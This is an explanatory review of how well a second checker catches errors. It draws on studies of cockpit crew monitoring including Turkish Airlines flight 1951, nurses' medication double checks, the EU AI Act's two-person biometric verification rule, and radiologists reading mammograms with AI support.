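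More than half of the late or omitted callouts were the "one thousand to go" call. The autopilot usually levelled the aircraft correctly, so pilots seldom saw harm from skipping the call.

Rank seems to affect cross-checking. When captains were monitoring, they corrected 27.9 percent of the first officer's deviations, but first officers who were monitoring pointed out only 12.1 percent of the captain's. If both noticed the same share and captains mentioned everything they noticed, first officers kept quiet about more than half of what they saw. But Dismukes and Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or spoke up less, and assertiveness training would help only if they noticed deviations without mentioning them.

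Even a rule that left no room for discussion did not reliably produce a challenge. Of eleven unstabilized approaches, nine were still unstabilized at the final height limit. One of those nine crews went around, and the other eight stabilized the aircraft before landing, one of them at only 200 feet.

The 18 percent figure depends heavily on what observers count as an error. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier study of airline flights in which crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study in which crews detected and managed 63 percent. Berman recorded trivial deviations that other observers probably ignored. He was also the only observer, so nobody could check his judgments, and crews who knew he was watching may have been more careful than usual. Every flight had more than one pilot, so the study cannot show how many errors a pilot alone would have left uncorrected.

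Berman could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not where the eyes were pointing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA researchers who tracked pilots' eyes found that pilots sometimes don't look, and sometimes look but see what they expect to see. Dismukes and Berman cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which experienced pilots commonly failed to notice changes in the automation's mode. Two pilots who expect the same mode could both look at the display and misread it, so counting glances would overestimate how much a second pilot adds.

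Accident statistics make monitoring look much worse because they leave out flights on which a second pilot corrected the error in time. The NTSB found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 percent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over a 12-year period. The presentation *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in five of 27 such US accidents, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch it.

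### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people, including all three pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the captain was instructing a first officer, who was the pilot flying. A third pilot sat behind them as a safety pilot, whose job was to warn the captain of anything they missed.

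The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The right one worked and fed the first officer's display and the autopilot. The left one gave a height of −8 feet and fed the captain's display and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. Because the left altimeter did not register a fault, the autothrottle kept using it.

| Time | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
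| 10:24:23 | 2,000 feet | The autothrottle has cut thrust to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown, and both main displays show "RETARD" |
| 10:24:36 | Descending | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure and the captain confirms it |
| 10:25:17 | About 800 feet | The captain begins reading the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | 750 feet | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
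| 10:25:47 | 460 feet | The control columns shake to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, at about 107 knots |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 feet | The pilots select full thrust, too late to recover |

The idle thrust looked normal at first because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual descent path, and it had to slow down and descend anyway. The pilots knew that an altimeter had failed, but neither their manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle relied on it. The Board concluded that they could not have been expected to work out the danger from the information they had.

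But they did not need to understand the altimeter to notice the speed, which both displays showed falling for 24 seconds before the stall warning. If each of the three pilots had independently had an even chance of noticing, all three would have missed it one time in eight. But they were all busy with the landing checklist, and the captain had just asked the safety pilot to alert the cabin crew. The Board found that no one was concentrating on the flight path and speed. Their shared task was therefore a common cause of the failure, along with the sensor, because a third pilot adds little as a check if he joins in the same task as the other two.

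*Cockpit Automation*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, suggests another reason. It cites the crash as an example of how pilots who always fly with the autothrottle on can lose the habit of checking their speed. This is plausible, since Turkish Airlines used the automatic flight system as much as possible, but the crash alone cannot show what these pilots' habits were.

The airline's scripted rule could have saved the flight even if the crew had not diagnosed the problem. It required a go-around if the approach was unstabilized at 1,000 feet in poor visibility, as this one was. The captain announced 1,000 feet and later 500 feet, but the crew continued. The callouts gave the height but did not require anyone to check the aircraft's condition against the rule.

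Having two pilots may even have delayed the recovery. When the stall warning began, the first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, and the Board presumes that this interrupted the first officer. The autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. Simulator tests showed that the crew could have recovered if they had applied full thrust immediately.

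One crash cannot show how often crews catch this fault. Albright, a pilot, writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the same aircraft had gone into the same mode on two earlier flights. The Board also describes two comparable incidents shortly before the crash, which the crews did not report because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases on other flights and concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene. That may be true of most crews, but the aircraft's safety then depended on the pilots noticing every time.

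After the crash, Boeing told crews to monitor their speed and the automation's mode carefully. In December 2009, the FAA published additional training scenarios for this type of aircraft that included false radio altimeter readings. The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible warning for low speed. Such a warning seems a more promising remedy for the problem on flight 1951, because pilots can hear it while they are reading a checklist.

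### Whether training improves error detection

Training could change pilots' attitudes, their behaviour or the number of accidents, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Early CRM courses aimed to change attitudes, but Shively and colleagues note that such changes were hard to measure and to carry over to the cockpit. A first officer may agree that junior pilots should speak up and still say nothing, because constantly pointing out harmless deviations would make the flight tense.

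Behaviour is a better measure, and instructors now assess it in simulators and on real flights. Berman observed that crews still left most deviations uncorrected long after CRM training had become routine, but he had no untrained crews for comparison, so his observations don't show that the training failed. A comparison over time would also need a consistent definition of an error. An airline that counted every trivial deviation before the training and only serious errors afterwards might appear to double its detection rate without improving.

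Passing an audit is even weaker evidence. Turkish Airlines' audits before the crash had found no problems with its crews' use of crew resource management (CRM) or adherence to standard procedures, but the Dutch Safety Board found that the crew of flight 1951 had not communicated as those procedures required.

Accidents are the most important measure but the hardest to use. Shively and colleagues credit years of teamwork training with contributing to aviation's safety record, but aircraft and warning systems also improved over the same decades. Individual airlines have too few accidents for researchers to separate these causes. For example, if an airline expects one serious accident per decade and training halves that risk, its chance of a decade without an accident rises from about 37 percent to about 61 percent.

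A more informative test would randomly assign crews to different training, then have them fly a simulator in which the automation makes errors that they could detect from another instrument. Researchers could record separately whether each pilot looked at the instrument, noticed the error and spoke up. Skitka's training experiment didn't test this, because it taught students to check the instruments rather than each other. The evidence that crews correct many wrong entries is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so because of CRM training.

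### Automation as a crew member

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to the automation itself. Pilots and automation would share a plan, monitor each other and explain their suggestions. "Working agreements" would specify who does what and when the automation should notify the pilot. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own but ask the pilot to confirm the route if it detects a hazard. The proposal draws on research into teams of people and machines, but Shively and colleagues do not test whether such a crew would catch more errors.

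Better communication from the automation might have helped on flight 1951. The displays showed "RETARD" but not the reason for it. If they had shown that thrust was at idle because the measured height was −8 feet, the error would have been obvious at 2,000 feet. Automated alerts might also help when first officers stay silent out of fear of the captain, as Dismukes and Berman suspected some did.

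But speaking up helps only if the message is relevant. On flight 1951, a landing-gear warning sounded repeatedly during the approach while the captain's display showed −8 feet, but none of these warnings indicated that the aircraft's speed would later fall. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar limitation on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after leaving Singapore in 2010. The alerting system listed a long series of failures and often prompted the crew to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. The pilots eventually stopped following the alerts and determined what still worked, which let them plan a safe landing.

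Automation that is called a teammate is not necessarily an independent checker. For example, an automated monitor that used only the left altimeter would have confirmed the autothrottle's mistake. Some versions of the 737's software could compare the two altimeters, but the Dutch Safety Board found that this had not fully eliminated the unwanted cuts in thrust. Comparing two readings can reveal a disagreement, but the software needs other information, such as the altitude measured by air pressure, to determine which reading is wrong.

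## Independent and shared double checks

In a cockpit, the second pilot hears the first pilot's number before reading the display. When two nurses check a medicine, many hospitals instead ask the second nurse to reach an answer before the first gives any hint of theirs. Nurses rarely work this way, and researchers have hardly tested whether it would help.

### What the second checker knows

Hiding the first person's answer is one way to make a check more independent, but the second checker may still know who did the first check, what the aid recommended, or that someone has already checked.

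| What the second checker knows | How it can bias the check | How it can reduce effort |
|---|---|---|
| The first person's answer | They look for evidence that it is right | They skim whatever their colleague has covered |
| Who gave the answer | They defer to a senior colleague | They rely on someone who is usually right |
| The aid's output | They start from the same wrong value as the first person | They don't work out the answer themselves |
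| That a first check took place | They assume that the obvious errors are gone | They feel less responsible for the result |

If a nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague, "That's 4 millilitres, isn't it?", the colleague will look for a 4 on the scale. Researchers call this a primed check. Without the question, the colleague would have to read the scale and then compare the reading with the order.

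Seeing the first checker's answer can also help the second. If the first has marked the defects on an image, the second can spend all their time on the unmarked areas. Checkers who work without seeing each other's answers repeat the same work, and someone must then compare their results.

Software can hide the first checker's name, but a nurse at the bedside knows whose work they are checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, suggests that double checks in hospitals may never be truly independent for this reason. Knowing the colleague doesn't always make the check worse, since people may look harder at the work of someone they consider careless.

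Hiding from the second checker that a first check took place is harder still, because an organization would have to mix checked cases with unchecked ones and make them look alike. It can more easily keep the first checker from knowing which cases will be checked again. If a pharmacy rechecks a random tenth of its prescriptions, the first pharmacist knows that nine out of ten will get no second check and has little reason to relax.

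None of this helps if both people have read the same wrong recommendation, like the two pharmacists who saw the same dose on the screen.

### One person checking after another

When people check in sequence, the second starts from a finished result. If the first person catches a share p of the errors and the second catches a share s of those that remain, the pair catches

p + (1 − p)s.

The pair therefore can't do worse than the first person, as long as the second doesn't undo correct work. It can do worse than one person working alone only if the first checker also relaxes because they expect a second check.

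Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied a task in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, people in the second position could see how well the first person was doing. When they found that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less and less over time. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. This fits Karau and Williams's explanation of loafing.

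The finding concerns the second person's work. A pair with a nearly perfect first checker may still catch more than most people would alone. The second person's loss of effort matters more when the first person misses more. The percentages in the table are invented.

| First person catches | Total if the second catches 80% of the rest | Total if the second catches 60% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 98% |
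| 80% | 96% | 92% |
| 60% | 92% | 84% |

When the first checker is very reliable, a relaxed second checker makes the pair miss one additional error in every 100. If the first checker is ill or exhausted and catches only 60 percent of errors, relaxing makes the pair miss eight additional errors instead of one. The second checker probably got into the habit of relaxing on ordinary days and may not notice when the first is catching fewer errors.

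Hiding the first person's results should prevent this gradual decline, because the second person could no longer see how reliable the first one is, though they might still assume that the first person is reliable. The effort ratings from Cymek's image inspectors offer only weak support for this.

The robot experiment leaves the same question open. Everyone who worked with the robot saw its marks from the start and was told to add missed defects and delete wrong marks. Another group could have searched the boards before seeing the marks. If that group had found as many of the five defects the robot missed as people working alone did, the marks themselves would be the likely cause of the lost attention.

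### How nurses double-check medicines

A children's hospital in Sydney required independent double checks for most medicines. Its policy barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check, and a flow chart showed what each nurse should do. In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records.

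| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with an independent double check | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 double-checked doses | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 other doses | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means double-checked doses had lower odds of an error, after adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Most of these errors would not have seriously harmed a child.

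When the policy required an independent check, nurses did one for 1 percent of doses, a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. Observers called a check primed if there was even one hint at any step, so some of these checks may have been mostly independent. There were far too few fully independent checks to analyse separately, so the study cannot show whether they work.

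This is better evidence that primed checks achieve little, but it is not conclusive. The confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Only 231 doses that required a double check did not get a complete one. The researchers counted partial checks as no check, which could hide some of the benefit. Nurses may also have skipped the check for simpler doses. The check probably did not cover some of the errors. The researchers counted giving an intravenous drug at the wrong speed as an error, but the steps they list for the check cover the order, the dose, the preparation and the patient, not the speed.

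When nurses could choose whether to ask for a double check, the doses that were double-checked had fewer errors. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, at 17.3 per 100 with a double check and 29.0 without. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. A colleague who is told that something looks odd has a specific reason to look carefully, unlike one doing a routine check. But nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, and the statistical adjustment could not remove that difference.

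A double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, the required checks would take about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, lists some reasons nurses skip checks: frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no second nurse nearby and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Two signatures on a chart don't show whether the second nurse recalculated the dose or approved it without doing so, and the review warns that a documented check may not be independent or attentive.

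### Comparing one nurse with two

Koyama and colleagues searched for every quantitative study of double checks in hospitals up to October 2018. They found 13 and rated only three as good. One of these measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. Another was an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, which found that double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. No study measured harm to patients, and only three distinguished independent from primed checks.

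In the largest trial, published in 1992, wards for elderly patients switched between one and two nurses over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about one recorded error in every 1,160 doses. A time study on a geriatric ward estimated that single checks would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, preventing one recorded error takes about 20 hours of work. The true figure may be much lower, because the trial relied on voluntary reports for some types of error and must have missed many.

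A trial of 5,238 insulin injections seemed to favour double checks until the researchers allowed for each nurse having given many injections. A more basic problem was that nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors in the other group. This difference could have made double checks look effective even if they were useless.

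The remaining trial, which Koyama and colleagues rated good, used a simulated patient and 43 pairs of nurses. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug and watched to see whether the nurses noticed them.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Two independent nurses should find | Found with a double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 79% | 100% |

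The third column applies the formula for two independent checkers to the results for a single check. The pairs beat that benchmark on both errors, but this probably doesn't show that nurses find more errors by talking than by working apart. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. The difference for the wrong dose is based on only nine detections in all and could be due to chance.

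In the trial, nurses found the wrong dose more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other, which hints that independence helps. But the researchers randomized pairs only to a single or a double check, not to the type of double check, so the pairs that checked independently may have been more careful. In some pairs, the second nurse reassured or hurried a colleague who was rightly worried. This made the error harder to catch, which is the kind of damage Sagan warned about.

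The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization that advises hospitals, objected to the review's conclusion that the evidence for double checks is insufficient. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because most of the disappointing results concern primed checks or checks of an unknown kind and so are weak evidence against independent ones. But the Sydney hospital's detailed policy produced hardly any independent checks, so hospitals that want them probably need to require them for far fewer drugs.

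### When a machine supplies the value

Koyama and colleagues distinguish errors that start inside one person, such as misreading a syringe, from errors with an outside cause. If one nurse misreads a syringe, a colleague has a separate chance to read it correctly. An outside cause, such as an illegible order, can mislead both nurses. A wrong value from a computer is also an outside cause, but the nurses may be less suspicious of it because it is legible.

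Very few studies test how well two people check an automated aid. None of the three trials planted an error in a computer, a smart pump (an infusion pump with built-in dose limits) or a barcode system and then asked two people to check it. The closest evidence is about how people check when such equipment is present.

In a study of nurses in Sydney, the odds of completing a required double check were 28 percent lower with an electronic medication chart than with a paper one, possibly because both nurses had to log in. The study doesn't report how often the electronic chart was wrong, or whether a second nurse noticed.

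In a study of 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient with a double check, 16 of 23 with a single check and 4 of 12 with barcodes. These numbers are small, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Barcode scanners also miss errors in the order itself, such as ten times the right dose, because they compare the package and the patient's wristband with the order in the computer.

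A double check can come too early to catch errors in setting up a pump. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed 17 discrepancies when nurses calculated infusion rates or programmed a pump for intermittent infusions, and 14 of them had major consequences. People made these errors, not an aid. The errors arose while nurses were giving the drug, after the double check, when the second nurse might already have moved on to another task.

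In those simulations, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, so the checks could have caught them, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. In the other 15, the check evidently never covered that step, so a more attentive second nurse would not have caught the error without a more complete procedure. Resuscitation is an extreme setting, and with only 29 errors the true catch rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

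Researchers could test this directly by planting a tenfold overdose in a prescribing program and randomly assigning second checkers to four groups. Half would see the program's dose at once, and half would first calculate a dose from the patient's weight. Within each half, some would also see the first nurse's answer. Hiding the program's dose should matter much more than hiding the first nurse's answer for catching the program's errors, and much less for catching the nurse's slips.

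### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a double check for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares a face on camera with a database and proposes a name. The organization using the system may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

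The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This second exception could exempt many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

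Both people must confirm the match, so either can block it. This leads to more false rejections, but they seem worth accepting when a false match could lead security staff to detain an innocent person.

The Act does not define "separately". It most naturally means that each person judges without relying on the other's verdict, which would rule out a supervisor countersigning a colleague's decision. It can hardly mean that neither person knows the system's proposed match, since they have to verify that match. The Act's explanatory recital 73 allows one of the two to be the system's operator and says that automatic records of the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. However, a log showing that two people clicked "confirm", like two signatures on a medication chart, does not prove that the second person examined what they were confirming.

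So two people who see the same proposed match can probably satisfy the wording. Recital 73 links its purpose to the serious consequences of an incorrect match, and whether two people serve that purpose depends on why the match is wrong. A search of a large database returns the most similar faces it contains, so its false matches tend to be people who look alike. Suppose half of the false matches are easy to spot and half are close lookalikes, and each verifier wrongly confirms 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the lookalikes.

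| How the second verifier works | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|
| No second verifier | 30% |
| Judges the same match without seeing the first verdict | 13% |
| Sees the first verdict and confirms 80% of what the first confirmed | 24% |

With these invented numbers, keeping the verdicts separate prevents nearly three times as many false confirmations as letting the second verifier see the first verdict. But the same lookalikes fool both people, so the remaining rate is 13 percent instead of the 9 percent it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

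An organization could do better by giving one of the two verifiers the camera image and several similar faces, without revealing which one the system proposed or how confident it was. If that person picked a different face or none, the organization would reject the match. This would not catch a database error that attached the wrong name to the right face. Both verifiers would correctly see the same person in the two pictures, and only checking the name against another source, such as an identity document, would reveal the mistake.

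## Two readers and AI in breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each breast-screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and the clinic may recall the woman for further tests if either sees something suspicious. Either reader can therefore prompt an action, whereas under the EU's rule for biometric matches, either of two people can block one.

Trials and screening programmes have tested AI in this process on hundreds of thousands of women. Most of these trials and programmes measure how many cancers are found, and only a few small studies show what readers do when the AI is wrong.

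### How double reading works

In programmes where two radiologists read each mammogram, they usually work independently. In Sweden, if either reader flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it and decide together whether to recall the woman. Some other programmes hold a discussion, or ask a third radiologist to decide, only when the two readers disagree. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

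Discussion between the readers is supposed to remove the extra false alarms that come from letting either one flag a mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study in which such discussions reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

Readers can also dismiss a cancer in discussion after one of them has found it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, the two readers flagged 318 of the 379 cancers, but 11 of those were dismissed in discussion. A reader who notices a cancer that the AI has missed may therefore still have to convince a colleague.

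### Where the AI can enter

The AI can take several places in this process, and its errors reach the readers at different moments.

| Role of the AI | Who sees its output, and when | Can it mislead readers before they judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for both readers | Each radiologist, while reading | Yes, both of them |
| Replacement of one reader | The people in the discussion, after the remaining radiologist has read alone | No, but it can mislead the discussion |
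| Triage to one or two readers | Each radiologist sees a risk score from the start, and may see marks on the image later | Yes, and a low score also removes the second reader |
| Safety net for each reader | A radiologist who has just judged a suspicious mammogram normal | Not through the alert |
| Third reader | The people in the discussion, after both radiologists have read alone | No, but it can mislead the discussion |

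When the AI supports both readers, a wrong verdict from it can lead both to make the same error. When it replaces one reader, the remaining radiologist judges independently of the AI, but only one person looks at each mammogram before the discussion. Adding the AI as a third reader keeps two independent radiologists but saves no reading time.

The idea of replacing one of the two readers with software is older than modern AI. In the British CADET II trial, which Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, two readers without software found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with computer-aided detection found 198. The single reader with software recalled slightly more women, 3.9 percent compared with 3.4 percent.

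### What the trials found

ScreenTrustCAD tested AI both as a replacement for a radiologist and as a third reader. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to discussion, so the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

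*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist with the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9 percent more. The AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, with an interval from 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more. The review classes both results as non-inferior, meaning that they rule out a loss larger than a limit set in advance.

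MASAI, a Swedish trial of triage, is the strongest of these studies because it assigned women at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women, half of whom had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7 percent of the total.

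The readers saw the score before they opened the mammogram. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks until readers turned them on, which they were supposed to do only at the end. The investigators hoped that a low score would make readers less likely to raise false alarms and that a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
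|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening found nothing. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

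The difference in interval cancers could be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more, which meets the trial's standard for non-inferiority. It seems safe to conclude that one reader with this AI, plus a second for the riskiest mammograms, does about as well as two readers without it, or better. But MASAI did not compare one reader using AI with two readers using AI, so it provides little evidence about what a second reader adds once the AI is there.

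The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomized, and radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. The system tagged some mammograms as normal and showed an alert when a reader cleared one it had classified as suspicious. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, readings with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). The same review reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 when AI assisted double reading.

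In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found about 14 percent more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages this result with those of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advises against using the average because the three studies addressed different questions.

These results have begun to influence recommendations. Gommers and colleagues say that programmes may consider adopting AI-supported screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes MASAI as confirmation that this approach has a role in future screening.

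### Why finding more cancers is not the same as catching the AI's errors

Detection and recall rates do not directly measure whether readers catch the AI's errors. The detection rate can rise even if readers become worse at finding the cancers the AI misses, as long as the AI finds enough cancers that readers would have missed.

Suppose two unaided readers find 75 of 100 cancers. An AI flags 80 of the 100, including 63 that the unaided readers found, and misses 20, including 12 that they found. With the AI's help, the readers find 76 of the 80 cancers it flags but only 6 of the 20 it misses. They now find 82 cancers instead of 75, but only half as many of those the AI misses.

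Counting interval cancers comes closer to measuring this but has the same weakness. The count includes cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. It can also hide a rise in cancers that readers overlook because the AI missed them, if readers overlook fewer cancers for other reasons.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives detailed counts from PRAIM. These allow a rough check because the AI also analysed the control group's mammograms, though its output was not used in reading them.

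| Mammograms that the AI tagged as normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If readers with AI had found these cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. The missing 16 could be cancers that readers overlooked because of the tag. Yet readers with AI sent just as many of these mammograms to discussion and recalled slightly more of the women, which suggests they were still checking. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the women in the AI group may also have had fewer cancers. With only 45 cancers in all, the difference could also be due to chance.

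Even if all 16 were real losses, readers probably found more cancers than that because of the alerts. They saw alerts for 2,233 mammograms and accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases turned out to have cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. These counts don't show how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that readers rejected.

### Readers who receive wrong advice

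Researchers have to know when the advice is wrong to measure reliance directly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the figures in the second and third columns of the table below, and the last column applies the formula for two independent checkers.

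| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | At least one of two independent readers correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 36% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 70% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that readers followed wrong advice in 20 to 45 percent of cases. Those figures seem to be the shares of cases that readers rated correctly, so readers were wrong in about 55 to 80 percent.

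Two very experienced readers would still be a considerable safeguard if their errors were independent. Real pairs would probably do worse than the last column, because both readers would accept the most convincing wrong suggestions. A clinic also would not use an AI that is wrong in 30 percent of cases, although readers should, if anything, be more suspicious of a less reliable aid.

Dratsch and colleagues tested individuals, while Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied the whole process, in which two readers judged each case without seeing each other's verdicts and every flagged case was then discussed. The radiologists first read the mammograms without AI. At least six weeks later, they read them again with an AI that scored each image and marked suspicious areas. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the AI alone flagged 261 of the 379 cancers and missed 118.

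| After the discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, of 379 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 124 | 53 |

With AI, the radiologists recalled 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had recalled before, a net loss of 23 despite double reading and a discussion. Double reading and discussion did prevent some losses, since the readers flagged 295 cancers with AI, and at least 34 of these must have been among the 118 that the AI missed.

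The published counts also give an idea of how much a colleague helped. After seeing the AI's output, the first reader stopped flagging 25 cancers and the second stopped flagging 32, but only 28 cancers lost every flag. A colleague's flag kept between 4 and 29 others under discussion, depending on how often both readers dropped the same one. During discussion, the radiologists dismissed the other 11 of the 39 lost cancers, although one reader had flagged each of them and the pair had recalled them the first time.

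This suggests that a second reader offers some protection when an AI overlooks a cancer, but the study can't show how much of the loss came from the AI. Radiologists sometimes change their minds when they read a mammogram a second time, and no group read twice without AI. The readers had also become unusually willing to flag images, probably because they noticed how many women had cancer. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, so its scores brought their decisions closer to normal practice. They flagged 23 fewer cancers but also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The avoided recalls would matter much more in ordinary screening, where about one woman in 200 has a detectable cancer.

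Readers mostly withdrew flags from images they had first rated only mildly suspicious, and rarely from images they considered likely to be malignant. Two readers are therefore most likely to defer to the same wrong score when a cancer is subtle, which is also when a programme most needs its second reader.

Neither study compares pairs of readers with single readers given the same wrong advice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could do this with their existing data, because each reader judged the mammograms separately with the AI's output. They could count how many of the 118 missed cancers each reader flagged and how many at least one of the two flagged.

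### Flags from the AI and flags from a colleague

The people who discuss flagged mammograms treat the AI's flags differently from a radiologist's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, analysed what happened to all 5,489 mammograms sent for discussion in that trial of 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Number flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
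|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

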